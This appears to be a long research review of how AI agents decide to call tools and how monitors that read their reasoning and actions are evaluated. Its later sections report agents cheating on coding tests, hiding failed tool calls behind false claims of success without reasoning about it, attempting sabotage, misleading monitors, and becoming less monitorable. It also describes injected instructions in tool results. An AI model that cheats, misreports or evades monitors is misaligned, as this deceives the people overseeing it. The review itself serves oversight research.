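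An actor can follow its instructions and still be wrong about the situation. In one puzzle, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far right, pushed right twice and got the box stuck, all while trying to carry out the planner's sub-goal. Among runs in which a judge model found that the actor had pursued every sub-goal, 82.9% contained at least one mismatch. A monitor that checked only whether the actor kept to the plan would have passed all of these runs.

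At least one mismatch appeared in 85% of the failed runs analysed. That alone doesn't show that mismatches cause failure, because a long run has many handoffs and a mismatch can be harmless. Changing what the actor knew while keeping the screen and the sub-goal fixed gave stronger evidence. When a sub-goal was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol handed control back to the planner in 0.4% of cases, compared with 94.5% when it had correct facts about the grid. Facts filled in at random had no such effect, so the format of the added information wasn't responsible.

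Li and colleagues then used the comparison as a check before the agent acts. When the two forms conflict, the scaffold pauses, gives both models the disputed fields and lets them discuss and revise their answers. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, success on one set of puzzles rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. On 361 desktop computing tasks, the scaffold improved on the better of two ordinary scaffolds by at most one point.

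The puzzles suit this method because a short form can describe everything relevant on the screen. The forms are self-reports, so a model might fill in a field correctly and then choose a move that doesn't fit it, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

### Judging that a tool is necessary and calling it

A single model can also make a correct judgement and fail to act on it. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, for instance because they needed live data. Others, such as translation, required none, and a third group mixed the two. Each model received every task twice. In one run it could only list the tools it thought necessary, and in the other it worked on the task freely.

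The score for both runs is the overlap between the tools the model chose, *X*, and the tools the task required, *T*:

*J*(*X*, *T*) = |*X* ∩ *T*| / |*X* ∪ *T*|

If a task requires no tools and the model chooses none, the score is 1. To find out whether judgement or action was weaker, the researchers took the share of tasks in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

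On tasks that required tools, this gap was 42.58 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B. The model nearly always named the right tools, but in 43.87% of tasks it then failed to use them correctly. The version that reasons before answering had a gap of 1.96 points, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 63.87% to 98.04%. Most other models had less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap fell from 10.00 to 3.87 points with reasoning turned on.

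Reasoning didn't help in the same way on tasks that needed no tools. The standard Qwen3-235B called a tool anyway in about 55% of these tasks, and the reasoning version in about 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that no tool was needed but then used one in 41.96% of them with reasoning, up from 23.12% without it. On mixed tasks, GPT-5 correctly judged whether a tool was needed but still acted wrongly 73.64% of the time.

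Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model turn a correct judgement into a call. For Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both sets of results also fit a simpler explanation, that the reasoning versions are more likely to use tools of any kind. That closes the gap between judgement and action when a task requires a tool and widens it when a task doesn't.

The two runs also use different prompts. A prompt for only a list of necessary tools draws attention to whether each one is needed, which a model working freely may never check. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from this difference. Another weakness is that language models wrote the tasks and did most of the checking behind the answer key, although people who reviewed 141 of the tasks agreed with the key in 96% of cases.

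## Measurements inside the model of when a tool call is decided

A model starts writing a tool call at the marker that opens it, but it may have decided on the action much earlier. If it decided before it began to reason, the reasoning could be a poor guide to why it acted. Several research groups have examined models' internal activity to find when the decision is made. Some found signs of it before the first word of reasoning, while others found little until near the end of the reasoning.

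### Probes and steering

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which researchers call activations. A linear probe is a classifier that gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the total into a probability. To build one for tool calls, a researcher records the activations *x* at one layer and one point in the text over many runs, and notes which runs ended in a call. The researcher then finds the weights *w* for which

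*p*(call) = σ(*w* · *x*)

comes closest to what happened. Here σ is a function that converts any number into a probability.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen run with a tool call above a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When one outcome is much more common, always predicting it gives high accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

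Because even a high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information, researchers also try steering, which means changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, averaged the activations over runs with a call (μ₊) and over runs without one (μ₋). Their steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

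*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

Software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards a call, and a negative α pushes it away from one.

### A call predicted before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two small open-weight models that reason before they act, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or explain that the available tools can't help. The other, built from parts of BFCL, mixes simple tasks that have a suitable tool with requests that none of the tools can handle.

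Probes applied just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC then fell to a low point about 5% of the way through the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time, and the prediction at the end almost always matched what the model did.

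For each model and benchmark, the researchers steered 100 runs that had originally ended in a tool call and 100 that hadn't. The table shows how many changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A steering vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

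The reasoning usually changed to fit the decision that steering produced. In one test, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two judge models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning and agreed on how to classify 161 of the runs in which steering had induced a call. In 108 of them, the reasoning mainly invented facts, default values or user wishes. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning more often hedged or wavered. For example, when asked to find a hair salon in Pleasanton, the model was unsure whether the city needed a state name and asked the user for more details.

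Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they deliberate in text. The probes support this more directly than the steering does. The researchers computed the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. The changed decisions therefore show that the vector influences the call, but not that it does so before the reasoning starts. Steering was also less effective with Qwen3-4B's reasoning switched off (on When2Call, it prevented 18% of calls and induced 29%), which suggests that part of the effect builds up as the model reasons.

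### Decisions that appear during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, got a very different result from Qwen3-8B. Their model follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

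The low early scores are informative because the same method detected an early decision when there was one. Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to give its decision without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone.

The main experiment was small, with 196 examples and conversations cut to three lines. In full conversations, the activations before the reasoning carried a modest signal beyond the text. By the end of the reasoning, the model has usually written its conclusion, so the probe's score there may come from detecting that conclusion in the text.

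Another way to follow a decision is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it choose. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among the four moves. By the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

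When the reasoning stated a choice explicitly, the preference had usually settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so a forced answer could have revealed the choice well before a reader saw it in the text. But Okcu and colleagues could identify the settling point only afterwards, by checking that the preference never changed again. During the run, a preference that is about to change can look the same as one that will last.

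*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used a similar method on reasoning problems and reports a sharper transition, often within a single step. In some set-ups, up to 87% of the reasoning came after the answer had stabilised. Okcu and colleagues found a gradual change, so neither pattern holds for every model and task.

### What a successful probe detects

A probe may predict a call because it detects the model's choice or because it detects something correlated with that choice, most obviously the wording of the prompt. A request with no suitable tool rarely leads to a call, so a text classifier might predict the outcome without access to the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and a constant guess. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only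 comparison. Their AUROC is far above the text baseline in *Why2Speak*, but that baseline comes from a different task. On benchmarks where many requests clearly do or don't match a tool, a text classifier might score much higher.

One way to limit this problem is to keep almost all of the prompt the same. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. They switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so its first token was either the marker that opens a call or ordinary text. Adding a steering vector at the last position of the prompt raised the call rate for "discuss"-type requests from zero to 100%, and subtracting it from "write"-type requests had the opposite effect.

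The same vector worked less well in long customer service conversations with many tools. It caused calls in 70.0% of the turns that had originally produced text, but prevented only 36.7% of the original calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. These results are strong evidence of an internal state that controls whether a call comes next. But reasoning was switched off, so that state came immediately before the marker, and the experiment can't show whether a reasoning model would stick to an earlier choice.

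Part of the tendency to call tools comes from the scaffold. Gong and colleagues found that neutral coding requests led to a tool call with an average probability of 0.85, and that removing the call-formatting instructions almost eliminated calls. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) also found that one component of the decision is shared across tools and others are specific to the tool or the scaffold. A model may therefore already be disposed to call a tool before it has processed the user's request.

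A probe can also detect whether a task needs a tool, as distinct from whether the model will use one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Probes predicted these labels before the model wrote anything, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models called tools even on tasks they could complete without them. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

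Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found that four small models either called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. They trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it called one. At the last token of the prompt, in the late layers that determine the next token, the two probes' weights were almost perpendicular. A probe that accurately detects need may therefore reveal little about what the model is about to do.

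Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probe on what the models did, which is the right target for studying decisions. But on a benchmark where models mostly behave sensibly, whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one often coincide, so a probe can predict either from signs of the other. Testing on runs where the two differ, as Cheng and colleagues did, would help show which one the probe detects.

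A probe in the middle of the reasoning may instead detect the words that come next. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% expected from guessing. A second probe of the same design identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

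The same confusion could arise with the calendar agent that planned to delete `evt_18` but then deleted `evt_17`. A probe placed just before the first mention of `evt_18` could detect the identifier the model was about to write, and a researcher could mistake this signal for a decision.

Han and colleagues also found the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, its final answer was easier to predict than the next option it would mention, and was predictable before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and position, so the researchers can't say which difference reversed the result. Even the Qwen3-8B result doesn't establish when the model committed to its answer, since a later step could still have changed it.

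*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were stopped partway through their reasoning, the answers they gave usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends comparing a probe's prediction with these answers before treating the prediction as a sign of commitment.

### Changing the reasoning changes the action

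If a model fixed its action before reasoning and then ignored what it wrote, replacing the reasoning would make no difference. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with an agent that moves files into an archive and must not touch locked ones. Background events show that a file's lock has changed but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason first, and in about 2% when it did.

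The researchers then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave each model the reasoning it had written for the other history. Neither model moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. Those counts nearly match how often each model moved the file when it was unlocked. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history affected at most two pairs.

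Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the action in just one pair. The rest of the reasoning still contained its conclusion and plan, so the command seems to depend more on these than on the stated facts. When an event had changed the lock since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

This experiment shows that the text carries a conclusion forward to the action, but it doesn't show when the model reached that conclusion. The model could have leaned towards moving the file before it wrote the original reasoning, and the reasoning could then have passed that choice on. Mouseli and Moayedi's results are therefore compatible with the kind of early tendency that Esakkiraja and colleagues found, but they count against the idea that the action bypasses the reasoning altogether.

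Okcu and colleagues also edited the text by adding a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model's preference always switched to the suggested move. At a probability of 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

In the same study, steering towards a particular move succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push. Steering did work in the tool-call experiments, but the setups differed. Okcu and colleagues changed at most the last 12 reasoning tokens and tried to select one of four moves, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the reasoning and changed a choice between two outcomes. The failure shows that this edit was weak, but the activations may still have influenced the move.

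Correct information doesn't guarantee the correct action either. In three cases, the grid-world model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. The file-moving agent provides firmer evidence. When Qwen3-8B received an accurate table of every lock but wrote no reasoning, it still broke the rule against moving locked files in 32% of its attempts. Having the information that a file is locked and applying the rule are separate steps, so a probe that detects the information could miss a failure to apply the rule.

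### Why the timing differs

The kind of task explains much of the disagreement. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five small models on several kinds of question. Probes applied before the reasoning began predicted the models' answers about anachronisms with AUROCs of at least 0.988. For logical deduction, where reasoning improved performance most, AUROCs ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. Recognising that a volume control can't play a song resembles the anachronism task, since the prompt already contains what the model needs. Working out a lock's current value from a series of events takes more steps, which leaves more to be decided during the reasoning.

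Deciding early can be reasonable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that later reasoning rarely changed an early tendency to refuse or comply with a request, but it also noted that some prompts are clear enough to judge immediately. Likewise, a model asked about the weather doesn't need long reasoning to decide to call a weather tool.

Model size explains less. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the AUROC for tool need was already 0.89 in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 0.94 in one with 70 billion. On logical deduction, the largest model in each of the two families tested had the highest score, so size may matter more on harder tasks. Results also differed within a single model, Qwen3-8B, whose final answers on multiple-choice questions were predictable early but whose decisions to speak were not. None of these timing results comes from the largest current commercial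 models, which may behave differently.

Subtracting what a text classifier can predict using only the words could shrink the early signal in *Therefore I am. I Think*, but it would not turn the flat scores in *Why2Speak* into an early decision, so it can't explain all of the disagreement. Researchers could settle more of it by running both tasks on the same models, with the same probes and text-only comparisons.

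### What the marker shows about timing

The calendar agent begins a tool call when it writes the opening marker, so it has chosen to make the call by then. The choice may have formed just before the marker or hundreds of tokens earlier, and the marker's position doesn't show which.

Some runs may contain no earlier decision to find. A model usually draws each token at random from its predictions. If it gives the marker that starts a tool call a probability of one half, the draw determines whether a call follows, and even a perfect probe could only show that the outcome was undecided.

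The arguments can also remain undecided after the marker. In the calendar example, only the last digit of the identifier shows which event the agent will delete, though the model may have selected that event earlier.

The marker's timestamp in a log therefore records when the model emitted the marker, which may be later than when it decided to make the call. Reasoning before the marker also doesn't prove that the model was still undecided while writing it. A scaffold can stop a bad call without determining when the model chose it, by waiting for the complete call and checking it before dispatch.

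## Tests of monitors that read reasoning, actions or both

To be useful, a monitor only has to predict something about an agent's action, such as whether the calendar agent is deleting the entry the user wanted removed. It doesn't need to know when the agent decided to act. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of an agent's actions.

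Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If an agent reasons in French and the monitor can't read French, monitorability is low even though the text contains all the information needed. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete. As Guan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), a model doing long multiplication may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation. So monitoring can still work when a model makes a decision internally early on, because the reasoning it writes afterward can reveal that decision.

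### Three kinds of evaluation

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer for each run. Guan and colleagues establish it in three ways.

An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the agent's input and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent. For example, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, or a patient's self-diagnosis to a medical case. They run the agent with and without the change but tell the monitor both times that the change was present, so the monitor has to rely on the agent's output.

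A process evaluation uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. In one physics question, the model must find a muon's speed from the distance it travels and its average lifetime. Experts listed three valid routes, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of these routes in its output.

An outcome-property evaluation uses tasks where researchers can tell what the agent did without reading its reasoning. In one set of coding problems, a solution must run faster than should be possible to pass the tests. If one passes, the researchers conclude that the agent cheated, so the monitor should flag the run.

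The suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. All the outcome-property evaluations involve tools, but most of the others don't.

| Kind | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Advice that may depend on stored facts about the user | Medical diagnosis, moral judgements, hinted maths and science questions, deliberate underperformance |
| Process | None | Maths, physics |
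| Outcome property | Impossible coding tasks, broken tools, sabotage of OpenAI's code, other harmful side tasks, tests for scheming | None |

### How the score works

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a run that has the target property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it does not flag a run that lacks the property. The score is TPR × TNR. A monitor that flags 80% of sabotage runs and passes 95% of harmless runs scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging every run scores zero.

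Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on how often an agent misbehaves, which makes it better for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. But it doesn't show what share of alarms are false. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain sabotage, the monitor in the example flags 80 of them and 495 harmless runs, so about six in seven of its alarms are false.

Process evaluations have no clear negatives, because a model can follow a valid route and still get the wrong answer through an arithmetic error. The researchers therefore set the true negative rate to 1, so the score equals the true positive rate.

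Intervention evaluations need a further adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint (*p*₀) and 85% of the time with it (*p*₁). The smallest share of hinted answers that must be due to the hint is

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets the full sensitivity score, and one that flags half of them gets 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.71. This scoring is lenient because, in the study's example, the hint accounts for about 94% of the hinted answers, given that the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses.

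### Reasoning, actions or both

Guan and colleagues gave monitors three scopes of the agent's output: the chain of thought alone, actions alone (here meaning tool calls, their results and the final answer), and everything.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as a monitor. The monitor was substantially more effective in almost every setting when it read only the reasoning than when it read only actions and outputs, and it generally did best when it read everything.

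Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar advantage in March 2025 for detecting reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. According to a summary in *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model detected reward hacking by a coding agent far better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it read only the agent's actions.

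The size of the advantage varies between models. On the tasks without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor from its actions but harder to monitor from its reasoning than any other model tested. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models. More text can also mislead a monitor. In a few of OpenAI's training runs, text in an agent's final response misled monitors, though the agent had probably written it to influence the model that assigned its reward.

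Longer reasoning generally made agents easier to monitor. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". Raising the monitor's reasoning effort also helped, and when the agent was o4-mini, it helped more if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning.

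OpenAI also asked agents follow-up questions after they had finished, such as whether they had used the hint. This improved monitorability, especially for agents that had reasoned little. Most of the benefit came from the agents' reasoning about these questions, because it revealed more than their answers did.

These comparisons varied how much the agents reasoned, but didn't test the same amount of reasoning in different places. They therefore can't show whether interleaved thinking, with some reasoning beside each tool call, is easier to monitor than one long passage at the start.

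### Where monitors missed misbehaviour

Monitors caught most misbehaviour in the five outcome-property evaluations. Guan and colleagues did a moderate search for misses, and the only ones they found in four of the five evaluations seemed to come from wrong labels, often because the definition of misbehaviour was ambiguous. False alarms were more common. In the sabotage tests, monitors often flagged agents that had tried a harmful side task and failed, although these attempts were originally labelled harmless. The researchers removed some of these cases.

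The exception was the evaluation with broken tools. Its tasks are impossible because information is missing or every tool call fails, and the agent misbehaves if it hides this from the user. In some runs where the agent did so, the researchers found no sign of the deception in its reasoning. They suggest that an agent can falsely report success without having to reason about it.

This resembles the fabricated results in Gurram's experiments, and reasoning may be the wrong place to look for it. When every call has failed, the tool results contradict a claim of success. A monitor that reads the actions can compare those results with the final answer, but one that reads only the chain of thought doesn't receive them.

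### Monitorability reports in 2026

OpenAI released most of the evaluation datasets in April 2026 and promised to report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models. It also added results to the published system cards (safety reports) for o3 and three GPT-5 models.

The release corrected a result from the original study, in which monitorability on the test of deliberate underperformance had seemed to fall late in one model's training. By then the prompt hardly affected the model's performance, so the score mostly reflected chance. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples for each question to check that the intervention has an effect, and the rest to calculate the score. Too few questions pass this check late in training to report a result, so the apparent decline disappears.

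Other developers have begun to use the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size that shows its full reasoning. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tasks and on science questions with an encoded hint.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Since this compares the models at similar lengths, shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decline.

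OpenAI notes that its evidence that Astra could escape monitoring comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try, and that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. Even so, the high monitoring scores of 2025 came from tests on an earlier generation of models, and developers can't assume that they carry over to new ones.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a test in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that is easier to run and needs no planted misbehaviour. A language model grades reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. Reasoning in an unfamiliar language, for example, could have full coverage but no legibility.

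They grade only correct answers to hard questions because they think a model is more likely to need its written reasoning for these. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

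When Emmons and colleagues scrambled the text or removed steps, the scores fell as expected, so the grader wasn't giving everything a high score. But the benchmarks were difficult questions and puzzles, not tasks with tools. The measure also doesn't check whether the reasoning matches the output. If the calendar agent explained clearly why it should delete `evt_17` and then deleted `evt_18`, its reasoning could still score well. The researchers leave such mismatches to separate tests.

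### Influences that reasoning leaves out

The choice of hard questions rests on an earlier argument that a model has to reveal its thinking when it can't solve a problem without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model in this position can still leave out something that influenced its answer.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. The researchers removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the diagnosis changed over thousands of runs. They used the same minimum share *R* as Guan and colleagues. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either fact as a reason.

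The model's reasoning helped produce its diagnosis rather than just justifying an answer it already had. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. When they added the missing fact after the model had settled on an answer, it produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the fact's influence therefore came through the reasoning, even though the text didn't state it.

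These results weaken any claim that reasoning reveals everything that matters, but they don't show that monitors would miss planned sabotage. The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The score also ignores false alarms, so a model that listed every fact as influential would get a perfect score. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when a task requires many consecutive steps of reasoning about the monitored property. Planning a concealed change to a codebase may require this, but slightly preferring one calendar entry over another probably doesn't.

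### Objections to the evaluations

Comparisons between models are inexact because two models' scores on the same dataset can come from different questions. An intervention evaluation uses only the questions on which the intervention changed the model's behaviour. Guan and colleagues drop an evaluation for every model in a comparison if one model provides too few usable cases, but the remaining evaluations can still use different questions for different models.

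Many of the evaluations also test whether a model explains ordinary reasoning well, which isn't the same as revealing harmful plans. Guan and colleagues argue that misbehaviour may become too rare to measure as models improve, while these neutral tests will still work. They found correlations between neutral tests and tests of misbehaviour, which give some support to using the neutral ones. OpenAI still calls it an open question how well neutral tests predict real failures.

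The outcome-property evaluations are closer to a monitor's purpose, but their labels can be wrong. The coding task labels depend on no honest program being able to meet the limits on length or running time. If an agent writes an honest program that does, it is still labeled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly reports no cheating is scored as wrong. This risk grows as agents become better programmers.

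### Judging the action, and in time

A monitor also has to raise the alarm soon enough to stop the action. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, including harmless controls. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, a tool result contains a malicious instruction.

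The harm window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, commits to forwarding the stolen data at message 67, and makes the tool call to forward it at message 68. A monitor gets credit on this transcript only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

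The table shows three monitors built on Gemma 4. The timing columns give the share of harmful runs that each monitor first flagged inside the window, while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC, split requests | AUROC, injected instructions | In time, split requests | In time, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, judges its overall intent | 0.960 | 0.521 | 17% | No usable threshold |
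| Whole conversation, judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 | 43% | 95% |
| Current message only, judges the agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 | 33% | 62% |

Asking monitors about the agent's action instead of the whole conversation made little difference to how well they detected split requests, but it raised their performance on injected instructions from near chance to almost perfect. Their timing on split requests was poor mainly because they flagged preparatory steps too early.

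The end of the window is also easier for researchers to locate than the start. The window ends at an explicit tool call, which gave the monitor a clear deadline. It starts at the agent's first harmful commitment, which a language model had to identify. In a check of 40 transcripts, different models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

Most of the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused instead of making its first harmful commitment. A check tied to tool calls might avoid some of these alarms, because a plain refusal contains no call to block, but Pramod and colleagues didn't test one.

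A clearly marked call can still be wrong in ways its form doesn't reveal. Gurram built a simple monitor that reads the agent's existing records without using a language model. It could detect execution errors. But when the scaffold replaced a correct argument with a wrong but valid one, the monitor's schema check fired in 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% without the change. The monitor also couldn't detect a fabricated result when no call had run, because it had no tool result to compare with the answer.

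Logs of actions can also omit much of what an action does. As *AgentSpy* (2026) explains, when an agent runs a helper script, its log records one command but not the files the script changes or the computers it contacts. The paper's system therefore records activity at the operating-system level.

### The missing test of the boundary

There is strong evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor, at least for the models tested in 2025. Marking the boundary between reasoning and action may also help, but no published study appears to have tested this by changing the marker or the scaffold's format while keeping the model and task the same.

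Guan and colleagues' comparison of monitoring scopes doesn't show how a monitor would perform without a boundary between reasoning and actions. To show a monitor only one or the other, they needed output that was already separated into the two, so every scope they tested benefited from that boundary.

Other studies keep the format constant. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a study of safety checks for agents, used the same function-calling format for all four of its models instead of ReAct's original text format. This makes the models easier to compare, but the study can't measure the format's effect on the results.

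The closest experiment is *EPISTEME*, in which Bobadilla and colleagues added information at the boundary between planning and acting. Their scaffold rejects a shell command unless the model also declares the command's type and gives a reason of at least 20 characters. The seven types include collecting information, testing a hypothesis and making a lasting change. The scaffold compares the files before and after the command runs, and records a contradiction if a command declared as read-only has changed a file.

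The researchers tested two models on 206 coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Of 400 completed runs, 49 contained cheating as the benchmark defines it. Two people then judged whether the reasons attached to the relevant tool calls disclosed the cheating.

| Model | Completed runs | Runs with cheating | Disclosed in a reason | Contradicted by the files |
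|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 |

The reasons revealed 44 of the 49 cases, or 90%. In one, the agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests. The automatic comparison found three contradictions, all in runs that the reasons had already exposed. It had little chance to find more because agents made most edits with file tools, and the scaffold itself assigns the type for those edits.

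This is good evidence that a short reason beside a call can expose cheating. But every run required declarations, so the result doesn't show how many cases a reader would have found from the calls or the ordinary chain of thought. The raters also judged disclosure only in runs already classed as cheating, so the 90% has no matching false alarm rate and can't be converted to a g-mean² score. Because the scaffold added an explanation to the call, its success may come from the explanation rather than the boundary.

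We can only infer what a marker alone contributes. A monitor can use it to identify what the agent has requested and to know that any objection must come before dispatch, but not to determine whether the reasoning before the call mentions the agent's real reasons for it. Marking the boundary should therefore help most with finding actions and stopping them in time, and least with judging actions whose correctness depends on unstated reasons.

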